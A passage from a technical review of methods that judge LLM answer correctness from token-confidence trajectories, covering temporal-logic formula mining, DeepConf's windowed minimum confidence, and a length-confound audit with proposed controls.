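A template is a formula with some of its numbers left open. In □[0,b] (c ≥ μ), the open numbers are the threshold μ and the time bound b. If b is at most 1, the running example (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90) satisfies this template when μ is at most 0.60. If b is 2 or more, the interval includes the dip at step 3, so μ must be at most 0.40.

Raising either number makes the formula harder to satisfy, so if it is false for b = 2 and μ = 0.5, it is also false whenever b ≥ 2 and μ ≥ 0.5. Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues call such templates monotonic, and several procedures use this property to rule out regions of parameter values with a single check.

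Choosing among the values that fit is harder. Taking the ones with the highest robustness fails when all the examples are good ones. On the running example, □[0,4] (c ≥ μ) scores 0.40 − μ, so the best μ is the lowest one allowed, and the resulting formula is true of almost anything. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, replace robustness with a measure that rewards satisfying the formula by a small margin. For a predicate with robustness r, it is

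θ = 1 / (r + exp(−βr)) − exp(−r).

With β = 20, θ is −0.97 at r = −0.1, 3.34 at r = 0.1 and 2.57 at r = 0.3. A larger β moves the peak closer to r = 0 but makes the numerical search less stable.

### Fitting a formula to labelled signals

Given both correct and incorrect answers, the aim is to find a formula that separates them. Suppose the lowest confidence is 0.92 and 0.85 in two correct answers, and 0.80 and 0.60 in two incorrect ones. Then □ (c ≥ μ) separates them for any μ above 0.80 and up to 0.85. A search program can use robustness to tell which way to adjust a candidate μ, because robustness changes gradually. The number of misclassified answers doesn't show this because it changes in jumps.

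Kong, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data*, use it to learn the shape and the numbers together. For N signals with labels y_i and robustness ρ_i, their program minimises

J = (1 / N) · Σ loss(y_i, ρ_i) + λ · (number of predicates).

Without the second term, the formula could grow as complex as the data. The program begins with formulas that have one temporal operator and one predicate. It fits their numbers by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse value to avoid getting stuck. It then drops the worst formulas, joins the rest with ∧ or ∨, and repeats until it misclassifies few enough signals.

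Kong and colleagues tried this on 600 simulated tracks of cattle, some of which strayed through a gap in a fence. The program was not given the gap's location, but its formula contained the boundaries x = 25.00 and y = 58.99, close to the gap's true corner at (25, 60), and classified every track correctly. The formula could be compared with the true gap because the tracks were simulated. Nobody knows the true formula for a mistaken chain of thought, so we can only test whether a mined formula gives good forecasts on new answers.

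### Building nested formulas from simpler ones

The number of possible formulas grows rapidly when operators can be nested. A later version of TeLEx, which Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues also describe, therefore builds formulas in rounds. It fits simple formulas first, keeps the promising ones, and then nests them inside another operator or joins them with "or".

Mao, Venkat and colleagues do the wrapping with a device called signal lifting. A formula has a robustness value at every step, so its values form a signal of their own, which a program can add to the original data. On the running example, □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.75) gives

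r = (−0.15, −0.35, −0.35, +0.05, +0.15).

The template ◇[0,3] (r ≥ 0) scores +0.05 on this new signal. The nested formula ◇[0,3] □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.75) gets the same score, but with the template the program only had to handle a predicate and one operator.

Discarding parts that are useless alone shortens the search, but some of them may be valuable in combination. To avoid losing these, TeLEx keeps a varied set of formulas in the early rounds, including some that the examples violate. Mao and colleagues combine templates that already discriminate well, so their search could miss such combinations.

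### The templates for confidence

Mao and colleagues study three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B, on four benchmarks: 213 mathematics questions from the Gaokao, over 10,000 causal reasoning questions from CLadder, 13,679 science questions from SciQ, and 6,511 questions from the 23 tasks of Big-Bench Hard (BBH). All the questions are multiple-choice or have two possible answers. Each trajectory gives the average token probability at each step. They split the data into five parts and report averages over five test sets.

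The search starts from some templates meant to recognise right answers and others meant to recognise wrong ones. The paper reports 14 templates but lists 12.

| For right answers | For wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Always high: □ (c ≥ μ) | Eventually low: ◇ (c ≤ μ) |
| High at the end: □ (c ≥ μ) over the last steps | Low at the end: ◇ (c ≤ μ) over the last steps |
| No sharp drop: □ (Δ > −ε) | Sharp drop: ◇ (Δ ≤ −ε) |
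| Gain: mean at the end exceeds mean at the start by ε | Loss: mean at the start exceeds mean at the end by ε |
| High at the start: □ (c ≥ μ) over the first steps | Final decline: □ (Δ ≤ 0) over the last steps |
| Low variance over the whole answer | "Recovery": ◇ (c ≤ μ₁) ∧ ◇ (c ≥ μ₂) |

The name of the last template is misleading, because the formula doesn't require the low step to come before the high one. An answer that starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.40 satisfies it, as does one that recovers. Shuffling the steps would not affect this template or three others in the list ("always high", "eventually low" and "low variance").

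For each template, the program looks for the numbers that minimise the log loss,

L = −(1 / N) · Σ [ y_i · log p_i + (1 − y_i) · log(1 − p_i) ],

where p_i is a probability computed from the robustness of answer i. Templates for wrong answers use the same loss with the labels swapped. The log loss punishes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster minimises it in expectation by stating true probabilities. Any reasonably flexible method that minimises it on enough labelled answers should therefore come out fairly well calibrated, with or without temporal logic.

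### A sigmoid and a small network

The S-shaped function introduced earlier, with a fitted slope α and offset β, converts robustness to probability. The main defect of the hand-written scores was that they could never exceed a ceiling such as 1 − τ. The fitted function removes this defect because α and β can place the forecasts anywhere between 0 and 1. Each formula gives one probability p, which is replaced by 1 − p if the formula is for wrong answers, and a weighted combination of these values gives the final confidence.

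The offset has a side effect on how one can read the formulas. For "always high", the quantity inside the function is

α · (lowest c − μ) + β = α · (lowest c) + (β − αμ).

Raising μ by 0.1 and β by 0.1α leaves the forecasts unchanged. Infinitely many values of μ give the same forecasts if β is adjusted to match, so the fitted μ does not identify a level below which a model is in trouble. The same holds for any formula with a single threshold. Mao and colleagues present readable formulas as an advantage over black-box classifiers. The shape of a formula is still readable, but its fitted threshold can't be interpreted on its own.

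In the full method, a small neural network called a hypernetwork sets the thresholds, the time bounds, α and β separately for each question. It takes the question and the trajectory as input, along with 16 summary statistics such as the mean, minimum and slope. The formulas use smooth versions of minimum and maximum so that the hypernetwork can be trained by gradient descent. The hypernetwork has 2.67 million parameters, about 0.03% of the size of the language model.

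Since the network sets β for each question, it can raise or lower the forecast regardless of the formula's robustness. It could in principle learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, leaving the formula with very little effect on the forecast. Mao and colleagues also tested a version without the network, which uses the same numbers for every question in a benchmark and is the better test of the formulas themselves.

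They justify the network by reporting that the best thresholds vary a lot from question to question, while the time bounds stay fairly stable. But if each question contributes one answer with one label, its best threshold is hardly defined. For a right answer, the log loss of "always high" keeps falling as μ falls, so no value of μ is best. Their comparison of parameters between the five splits also seems to show a different pattern. For Qwen3-8B on BBH, the time parameters differ by 6.5 steps on average, out of about nine in a typical answer, while the thresholds differ by only 0.011.

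### Results against average token probability

The table compares the full method with the plain average of token probabilities. The "shifted average" column is not in the paper. It estimates the Brier score the plain average would get with the same constant subtracted from every confidence value.

| Model and benchmark | ECE: average → full method | Brier: average | Brier: shifted average | Brier: full method | AUROC: average → full method |
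|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SciQ | 0.055 → 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.505 → 0.521 |
| Qwen3, CLadder | 0.200 → 0.035 | 0.230 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 0.718 → 0.735 |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 0.150 → 0.109 | 0.177 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.800 → 0.777 |
| Qwen3, BBH | 0.339 → 0.052 | 0.354 | 0.239 | 0.224 | 0.536 → 0.650 |
| Gemma 3, SciQ | 0.396 → 0.048 | 0.404 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.551 → 0.581 |
| Gemma 3, CLadder | 0.127 → 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.644 → 0.667 |
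| Gemma 3, mathematics | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.171 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.821 → 0.836 |
| Gemma 3, BBH | 0.209 → 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.548 → 0.661 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 0.546 → 0.054 | 0.511 | 0.213 | 0.211 | 0.529 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3, CLadder | 0.402 → 0.009 | 0.413 | 0.251 | 0.233 | 0.507 → 0.519 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.550 → 0.103 | 0.530 | 0.228 | 0.225 | 0.511 → 0.569 |
| Llama 3, BBH | 0.510 → 0.012 | 0.502 | 0.242 | 0.232 | 0.567 → 0.586 |

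ECE falls in all 12 cases, and the fall is large. AUROC rises in 11 cases, but the median change is only about 0.02. The one decline, on mathematics with Qwen3, is within the spread between test sets.

ECE is sometimes very low even when AUROC is near chance. On SciQ with Qwen3, the ECE is 0.005 and the AUROC is 0.521, with a standard deviation of 0.150. About 97% of those answers appear to be right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.97 would do about as well.

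### How far a constant gets

The study of hand-written formulas lacked the shifted average as a control, but one can estimate that control's Brier score from the published figures. Let g be mean confidence minus accuracy. Subtracting g from every confidence value lowers the Brier score by exactly g². If confidence is too high in every bin, g equals the ECE, so the new score is Brier − ECE². If confidence is too low in some bins, g is smaller than the ECE and the shift helps less. The shift needs one number from labelled data and leaves AUROC unchanged.

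In several rows, the shifted average is almost as good as the full method. Summed over the 12 cases, it achieves up to 94% of the improvement in Brier score. Most of the gain that the formulas and the network make over average token probability therefore comes from correcting general overconfidence, which doesn't depend on how confidence changes over time.

AUROC does rise by 0.11 on BBH for both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which a constant could not achieve. The version without the network gets nearly the same values, 0.643 and 0.657, so the gain doesn't depend on reading the question. This is the study's best evidence that a trajectory holds useful information that its average lacks. But BBH mixes 23 tasks of different difficulty. If trajectories from hard tasks look different from those of easy ones, a formula can score well by separating hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't separate correct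 from incorrect answers within a task. Computing AUROC within each task would distinguish between the two explanations, but Mao and colleagues do not report it.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

The plain average uses no labels, so a fairer comparison is with another method trained on the same labelled trajectories. Mao and colleagues added one such test, on CLadder with Qwen3, to the ACL conference version of their paper. They used two neural networks, a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a Bi-LSTM, which reads a sequence in both directions. They trained each one once on the raw trajectories and once on the robustness signals of the mined formulas.

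| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.201 |
| MLP on raw trajectories | 0.331 |
| Bi-LSTM on raw trajectories | 0.182 |
| MLP with STL features | 0.041 |
| Bi-LSTM with STL features | 0.037 |
| Full method | 0.035 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the STL representation, since both networks do well with it and badly without it. The result suggests that small networks learn more easily from robustness signals. It also shows that the hypernetwork adds very little here.

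The raw-trajectory scores are suspiciously bad, though. A network can ignore its input and output the share of right answers in its training data, which would give an ECE near zero on CLadder. An MLP with thousands of labelled examples and an ECE of 0.331 has probably overfitted or failed to train properly, so its score is weak evidence about what the raw trajectories contain. The STL features also had an advantage, because the mining had already fitted their numbers to the labels. And the comparison reports only ECE, for one model and one benchmark, without error bars, so it can't show which inputs best separate right from wrong answers. A logistic regression on average confidence alone would have been a more informative baseline.

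*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a stricter design. Its learned classifier takes only the sequence of token confidences as input, not the question or the answer text. The hand-made scores it is compared with are computed from the same confidences, so any advantage must come from how each method uses the trajectory.

Mao and colleagues also varied the number of formulas. With 2, 10 and 16 formulas, half of them for wrong answers, ECE was 0.024, 0.020 and 0.023, and AUROC was 0.610, 0.617 and 0.614. They recommend ten, arguing that fewer underfit and more are redundant. However, the standard deviations are 0.005 to 0.009 for ECE and 0.006 to 0.008 for AUROC, so the three settings are indistinguishable.

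### Do wrong answers look alike across tasks?

Mao and colleagues mined a set of formulas from each benchmark separately and used Jaccard similarity to measure how much the sets overlap. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of formulas they share divided by the number of distinct formulas across both.

| Model | Formulas for right answers | Formulas for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.473 | 0.811 |
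| Gemma-3-12B | 0.549 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.532 | 0.744 |

They infer that failures follow similar patterns on every task, while success looks different from task to task. If so, a failure monitor could be used on a new task without new labels.

But four of the six templates for wrong answers are negations of templates for right ones. For example, "eventually low" is the negation of "always high", so fitting the first to wrong answers and the second to right answers is the same calculation, with the same best threshold and loss. If "eventually low" works on all four benchmarks, "always high" should too. The asymmetry must therefore come from the remaining templates, the composed formulas, or how the program selects which ones to keep.

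Similarity also depends on the size of the sets, and the paper doesn't report how much similarity to expect by chance. If the program picked four templates at random from a list of six for each benchmark, the expected similarity between two benchmarks would be 0.52. With five templates, it would be 0.72. Keeping one more template for wrong answers than for right ones would alone produce a good part of the difference.

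Reusing formulas on a new task tests the idea more directly. Mao and colleagues mined formulas on BBH, then applied either all of them or only those for wrong answers to the other benchmarks. The table compares the results for Qwen3 with those of formulas mined on the benchmark itself, without the hypernetwork.

| Formulas | SciQ: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | CLadder: ECE | CLadder: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
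| All, from BBH | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.258 | 0.685 |
| For wrong answers only, from BBH | 0.176 | 0.509 | 0.084 | 0.713 |
| Mined on the benchmark itself | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.057 | 0.719 |

The formulas for wrong answers transfer much better as measured by ECE. AUROC hardly changes, so the transferred formulas rank answers about as well as those learned on the target dataset. The transfer errors are mostly in the general level of confidence. Qwen3 seems to get about 60% of BBH right and 97% of SciQ, so forecasts suited to BBH are far too low for SciQ. On mathematics with Llama 3, though, reusing all the formulas worked better, with an ECE of 0.077 against 0.106 for the wrong-answer formulas alone.

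### Other baselines and cost

The paper also compares its method with self-evaluation, agreement between sampled answers, and two methods that use the model's internals. For one of these, InternalInspector, the SciQ and BBH results for both Gemma 3 and Llama 3 cannot be right, because the Brier score is below the square of the ECE. The most extreme of these four results pairs an ECE of 0.995 with a Brier score of 0.001. The average ECE of 0.411 reported for InternalInspector depends partly on them.

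On SciQ with Gemma 3, the scores for self-evaluation and the STL method cannot come from the same answers marked the same way, so comparisons between the two methods on this benchmark are unreliable. The STL method has a Brier score of 0.245 and a low ECE, which implies that between about 40% and 60% of the answers were right. Self-evaluation has a Brier score of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.601. Whenever a wrong answer gets at least as much confidence as a right one, their squared errors add up to at least 0.5, so at that accuracy a Brier score of 0.059 would require an AUROC of about 0.7 or more.

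One of the STL results is doubtful too. On CLadder with Llama 3, the version without the hypernetwork has an ECE of 0.010 but a Brier score of 0.285, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

The full method takes 0.55 seconds per answer, compared with 4.73 for self-evaluation, more than 10 for sampling several answers, and 2.64 for a third method. The paper describes its advantage over these three as "one to four orders of magnitude", but it is roughly nine times faster than self-evaluation and five times faster than the third method. Average token probability takes almost no extra time because it is a by-product of writing the answer.

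### Recurrent aggregation without logic

Mao and Venkat kept the idea that confidence has a history but dropped the formulas. Their method takes a token-weighted confidence q_i for each step and smooths these values exponentially:

p_1 = q_1, and p_i = δ · q_i + (1 − δ) · p_(i−1).

The last value is the confidence in the answer. For the q_i in the running example and δ = 0.5, the running values are 0.60, 0.65, 0.53, 0.66 and 0.78. The dip at step 3 lowers the last value, but only a quarter as much as the same dip at step 5 would, because step 3 has a weight of 0.125 in that value and step 5 has a weight of 0.5.

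The recurrent method has a lower ECE than the STL method on Gaokao mathematics, at 0.036 against 0.109 for Qwen3 and 0.051 against 0.131 for Gemma 3. On CLadder, the STL method has the lower ECE, at 0.035 against 0.051 for Qwen3 and 0.018 against 0.110 for Gemma 3. Small differences between the methods mean little, because the two papers report different results for the same baseline. Average token probability with Qwen3 on CLadder has an ECE of 0.126 in one paper and 0.200 in the other.

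The recurrent method learns only the value of δ from labels. Mao and Venkat tried a range of values and found that the best were between 0.2 and 0.6, but they do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose δ, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic. They report log loss instead of AUROC. On CLadder with Qwen3, log loss barely changed, from 0.552 to 0.549, while ECE fell by more than half. With Gemma 3, log loss worsened from 0.494 to 0.530. As with the formulas, better calibration did not always improve forecasts of individual answers.

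The update gives later steps more weight. Yu and colleagues' results support this for their own method, which tracks the probability of the final answer and performed best when it weighted later steps more heavily. The case is weaker for token probabilities. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that their ECE rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, so the steps the update weights most are also the worst calibrated.

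## How the length of an answer affects minimum and maximum scores

"Always" takes a minimum over steps, and "eventually" takes a maximum. Adding a step to a trajectory can lower its minimum but never raise it, and can raise its maximum but never lower it. When applied to a whole answer, "always" therefore becomes harder to satisfy as answers get longer, and "eventually" becomes easier, even if the model is equally confident in long and short answers.

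Suppose the confidence at each step is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The minimum of n such numbers exceeds x only if all n do, which has probability (1 − x)^n. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an expected minimum of 1/(n + 1). By symmetry, the expected maximum is n/(n + 1).

| Steps | Expected minimum | Expected maximum | Chance that □ (c ≥ 0.5) is true | Chance that ◇ (c > 0.8) is true |
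|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 3% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.1% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.0001% | 99% |

This becomes a problem when right and wrong answers differ in length. Suppose right answers have 5 steps, wrong answers have 10, and all the confidence values are independent draws from the same distribution. If we compare one answer of each kind, the lowest of the 15 values is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the wrong answer with probability 10/15. Ranking answers by their minimum therefore gives an AUROC of 0.67, even though the confidence values contain no information about correctness. By the same argument, ranking by the maximum gives 0.33, which is worse than chance. For the uniform values above, ranking by the average gives 0.50.

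Smoothness and the no-sharp-drop property also take a minimum over steps, so long answers are more likely to violate them. A formula that covers a fixed number of steps, such as the last three, avoids this effect as long as every answer has at least that many steps.

### DeepConf

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimum of this kind to choose among many answers to the same question. Sampling several chains of thought and voting for the most common answer improves accuracy but takes a lot of compute. Raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. The paper's method, DeepConf, tries to drop bad chains from the vote or stop them early.

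It measures confidence at token i from the k most likely candidates for that token:

C_i = −(1 / k) · Σ log P_i(j),

where the sum runs over those candidates. When nearly all the probability is on one candidate, the others have tiny probabilities and C_i is high. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.31, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80. These values are not probabilities, so ECE and the Brier score don't apply to them directly, but AUROC does.

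DeepConf averages C_i over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. One of its scores for a chain is the lowest of these averages, on the reasoning that an average over the whole chain can hide a local breakdown. Fu and colleagues do not use temporal logic, but this score ranks chains exactly as an STL formula would. Write w_t for the average over the window that ends at token t. Then

ρ( □ (w ≥ θ) ) = min over t of (w_t − θ) = (lowest w_t) − θ.

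Changing θ shifts every chain's robustness by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. Evidence about DeepConf's lowest average therefore also applies to the formula "always, windowed confidence ≥ θ".

Fu and colleagues scored each chain from an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by its least confident window, kept the top-scoring 10%, and weighted their votes by confidence. On four mathematics contests, this beat the best accuracy from majority voting by 0.26 to 9.38 percentage points, averaging 5.27. Keeping 90% of the chains gained only 0.29 points on average.

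"Deep Think with Confidence" reports its highest accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, 99.9% against 97.0% for majority voting. It used the average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, a score that covers a fixed number of tokens and takes no minimum.

DeepConf can also stop a chain as soon as its windowed confidence falls below a threshold. It sets the threshold for each question from 16 complete chains. The table shows some results for the stricter version, which sets the threshold so that only the most confident 10% of those chains would pass. The baseline is a majority vote among 512 chains.

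| Model and contest | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

Some of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops sampling once one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote. The contests are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so the 7.8-point gain there equals between two and three problems.

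In their main results, Fu and colleagues compare DeepConf with majority voting, not with a vote among the shortest chains. They cite a finding by Hassid and colleagues that preferring shorter chains can improve accuracy. If long chains are more often wrong and have lower minimum scores, DeepConf could pick better chains largely by picking shorter ones.

### An audit against chain length

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this explanation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 8,000 in total. Chains were limited to 8,192 tokens and averaged 3,761 on MATH500 and 2,081 on GSM8K.

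Mallappa computed AUROC within each problem, comparing right and wrong chains for the same question, and then averaged over problems. This prevents a score from doing well just by separating hard questions from easy ones. The method can only use problems with both right and wrong chains, which left 31 on MATH500 and 96 on GSM8K. Mallappa excluded chains that ran out of tokens before answering, since their length alone would identify them.

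To remove length from a score, Mallappa subtracted each problem's mean from both the score and the logarithm of chain length, then fitted one slope b across all problems:

remainder = (score − problem mean) − b · (log length − problem mean).

The length-removed AUROC ranks chains by this remainder. Suppose doubling a chain's length lowers its score by 1.4 on average. If a right chain of 2,000 tokens scores 12 and a wrong one of 4,000 tokens scores 11, the right chain ranks higher by raw score. But the wrong chain would be expected to score 1.4 lower because of its length, and it scores only 1 lower, so it has the larger remainder and ranks higher once length is removed.

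| Ranking | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest 2,048-token average, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens predicts correctness better than DeepConf's score on MATH500, by 0.130 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.257), and about equally well on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the confidence score is near chance on both. The intervals (0.372 to 0.607 on MATH500 and 0.463 to 0.575 on GSM8K) still allow a modest effect, so Mallappa's conclusion that the score then carries no information about correctness is a little too strong.

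Shorter windows helped only on MATH500. There, the minimum of an exponential average with a time constant of 256 tokens reached 0.684, which beat the 2,048-token window but not a simple ranking by length. On GSM8K, no other filter beat the 2,048-token window.

Controlling for length can also remove real information. If a model that is making mistakes both hesitates and writes more, low confidence and length are signs of the same problem, and the regression attributes everything they share to length. The result shows that the confidence score adds little information beyond length, but not why the two are related. To study that, Mallappa used altered copies of the signals.

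### Shuffled and phase-randomised signals

Mallappa took chains of at least 6,144 tokens and recomputed the lowest window average while including more of each chain. The first 2,048 tokens included give one window, and 6,144 give 4,097 overlapping windows. Each comparison is within a single chain, so differences between chains can't affect it. The table shows how far the lowest average fell.

| Signal | MATH500 | GSM8K |
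|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Same chain with random phases | 1.10 | 0.75 |

Shuffling a chain's tokens keeps its confidence values but randomizes their order, and the fall in the minimum shrinks to 0.15. Shuffling mixes high and low values evenly, and averaging 2,048 of them cuts the random variation by a factor of about 45 (the square root of 2,048). Every window therefore has nearly the same average, so extra windows hardly lower the minimum.

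Phase randomisation keeps more of the original signal. It splits the signal into waves of different frequencies and shifts each by a random amount without changing its strength. The slow drifts remain just as strong, but the dips no longer occur where the model had trouble. The scores of these copies fall even further than those of the real chains, so slow drift is enough to explain the decline, without any breakdown in the reasoning.

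The original signals drift slowly. Their power (how much of the variation occurs at each frequency) decreases steadily as frequency rises, so most of the variation occurs over long stretches of text. A moving average of 2,048 tokens preserves much of this drift, and a longer chain gives the signal more time to drift to a low point.

The explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K. Among correct MATH500 chains, the lowest window average has a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, while the correlation for mean confidence is only −0.08, so most of the dependence on length comes from taking the minimum. On GSM8K, mean confidence itself has a correlation of −0.50 with length. In addition, 75% of the answered GSM8K chains are shorter than 2,048 tokens, so each has only one window and its lowest window average is the same as its mean confidence.

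### Fast fluctuations and hesitation words

Wrong chains vary slightly more from one token to the next, with relatively more power in the fastest band (periods of two to three tokens) on both benchmarks. After the effect of length is removed, a score based on this band alone has an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. The GSM8K interval, 0.494 to 0.599, just includes chance, 0.5. After the same correction, a classifier trained on eight frequency bands reaches 0.601 on GSM8K (0.543 to 0.657) but only 0.509 on MATH500, where it had few problems to learn from. Adding the fast-band score to length did not improve on length alone.

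Correct chains have more power at periods of about 18 tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence or one line of algebra. Mallappa suggests that their reasoning may have a steadier rhythm, but did not test this. Neither difference would show up well in a trajectory with one average per step, because averaging over a sentence cancels most waves whose period is at most the length of the sentence.

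Mallappa also measured confidence around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Confidence falls sharply at such a word and takes about 50 tokens to recover. Its lowest point is 1.3 standard deviations below the chain's average on MATH500 and 1.0 below it on GSM8K. The dip has the same shape in right and wrong chains, but wrong chains contain more of these words. On MATH500 they have 6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in right chains, and on GSM8K they have 7.7, compared with 6.9. At those rates, an average MATH500 chain has more than 20 dips, whether it is right or wrong. A minimum over short windows depends only on the deepest dip, so it doesn't capture the difference in how many dips there are.

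### Choosing and stopping chains

Dropping low-scoring chains before the vote did not reliably improve accuracy. Across all the scores, keeping between 6% and 75% of chains gave accuracies of 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH500 and 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% and 91.0% for the full vote. MATH500 left almost no room for improvement because at least one of the 16 chains was right on only 92.5% of its problems. That figure was 98.0% on GSM8K, so a good score could have raised accuracy by several points.

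For early stopping, Mallappa ran four chains per problem to the end and used them to standardise the confidence of the other twelve. A stopping rule could end any of the twelve after its first 128 tokens. Besides moving averages with a threshold, Mallappa tried CUSUM, a standard test for a sustained drop. With z_t as the standardised confidence, it computes

S_t = max( 0, S_(t−1) − z_t − κ )

and stops the chain when S_t exceeds a limit. With κ = 0.5, the values z = −1, −1, +0.5, −2 give S = 0.5, 1.0, 0, 1.5, so low values accumulate and a recovery cancels them.

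None of these rules beat sampling fewer chains. On MATH500, with half the compute of all 16 chains, sampling fewer chains reached 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule reached 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, fewer chains reached 90.8%, CUSUM 89.4%, and the 2,048-token window 88.7%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using between 40% and 70% of the compute. The MATH500 gaps amount to only three or four problems, so they are weak evidence that stopping rules do worse, but there is no sign that they do better.

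Shorter chains are more often right, but cutting every chain at a fixed length was far worse on both benchmarks. The ranking by length compares chains for the same problem, whereas a fixed limit also removes correct chains on problems that need a long solution.

Mallappa's results do not refute those of Fu and colleagues, who used models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, harder problems and up to 512 chains per question. Mallappa notes that length and correctness may be related differently in that setting. *TokUR* (2025), a study of token-level uncertainty, includes ranking by shortness among its baselines. Running that baseline on the chains from the DeepConf experiments would show how much of DeepConf's gain depends on confidence.

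### Trajectories of about nine steps

The length effect found in chains of thousands of tokens can also affect a minimum over nine steps. In the example with independent values, the AUROC depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so right answers of 6 steps and wrong ones of 12 give 0.67, the same as right answers of 3,000 steps and wrong ones of 6,000.

Length has a weaker effect in real answers because their steps are not independent: some answers have high confidence throughout and others low confidence throughout. If confidence varies as much between answers as between the steps of one answer, and both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the AUROC for comparing 6-step with 12-step answers falls from 0.67 to about 0.59. This is still further from chance than the AUROCs of several of the mined formulas.

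The slow drift that Mallappa found matters less here. Averaging over 2,048 tokens removes nearly all the random variation between tokens, so only drift can make the minimum fall. Averaging over a 20-token step removes much less, so the result can be low by chance. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) applies DeepConf with 64-token windows because its problems need fewer tokens. A 300-token answer doesn't fill one 2,048-token window, but it contains 237 overlapping 64-token windows, so the minimum again depends on length.

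Length can also be related to confidence when the score doesn't involve a minimum. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that longer reasoning traces in vision-language models were associated with lower confidence on every measure it tested. This may be because hard questions lead to both longer traces and lower confidence.

Neither STL study includes a length baseline, and Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues do not report how many steps their answers had. If their formulas covered whole answers and wrong answers were longer, "eventually confident" would have given wrong answers an advantage, while the other two formulas would have penalised them.

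Mao, Venkat and colleagues study answers that average about nine steps, but they do not report a ranking by step count. Several of their templates, including "always high", "eventually low" and "sharp drop", depend on length when applied to a whole answer. Length could also explain part of their gain in AUROC on BBH, if answers to its harder tasks tend to be longer. Mallappa's design avoids this by comparing answers to the same question.

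### Controls for length

The simplest control is to rank the same answers by their number of steps or tokens and report the AUROC. If a formula does no better, counting steps gives the same result with less computation. If it does better, several other tests can show whether the advantage comes from confidence.

One way to remove the effect of length is to compare only pairs of right and wrong answers with the same number of steps. In the random example, any set of such pairs has an expected AUROC of 0.50, as it should. This method requires no assumption about how the score depends on length, but it discards most pairs. That loss would matter less for the causal reasoning and science benchmarks, which have over 10,000 questions each, than for the mathematics benchmark, which has 213.

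Another way to reduce the effect of length is to evaluate formulas over the same number of steps in every answer, such as the last four, but this ignores earlier mistakes. Dividing every answer into eight equal parts covers the whole text but introduces a smaller bias in the opposite direction. The parts of a long answer contain more tokens, so their averages vary less by chance and their minimum tends to be higher.

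Regression, as in Mallappa's audit, keeps all the answers, but a straight line may fit badly because the expected minimum falls quickly over the first few steps and slowly afterwards. If there are only a dozen or so different step counts, researchers can instead subtract from each score the mean for answers with the same count. To remove differences between questions as well, they would need several answers to each question.

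Shuffling the steps within an answer tests whether their order matters, but it can't change the score for "always high", which depends only on the lowest value. A better control for that formula replaces each confidence value with one drawn at random from all the answers, while keeping the number of steps in each answer the same. Any AUROC above 0.5 that remains, beyond chance variation, must come from length.

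## Monitoring model outputs as they arrive

Most of the formulas discussed so far score a finished answer, but a stopping rule such as DeepConf's has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. If a monitor could detect a problem partway through, a program could stop the model, warn the reader or have the model rewrite a passage. Engineers have built monitors for unfinished signals from aircraft, cameras and insulin pumps, and nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from those machines rather than from language models.

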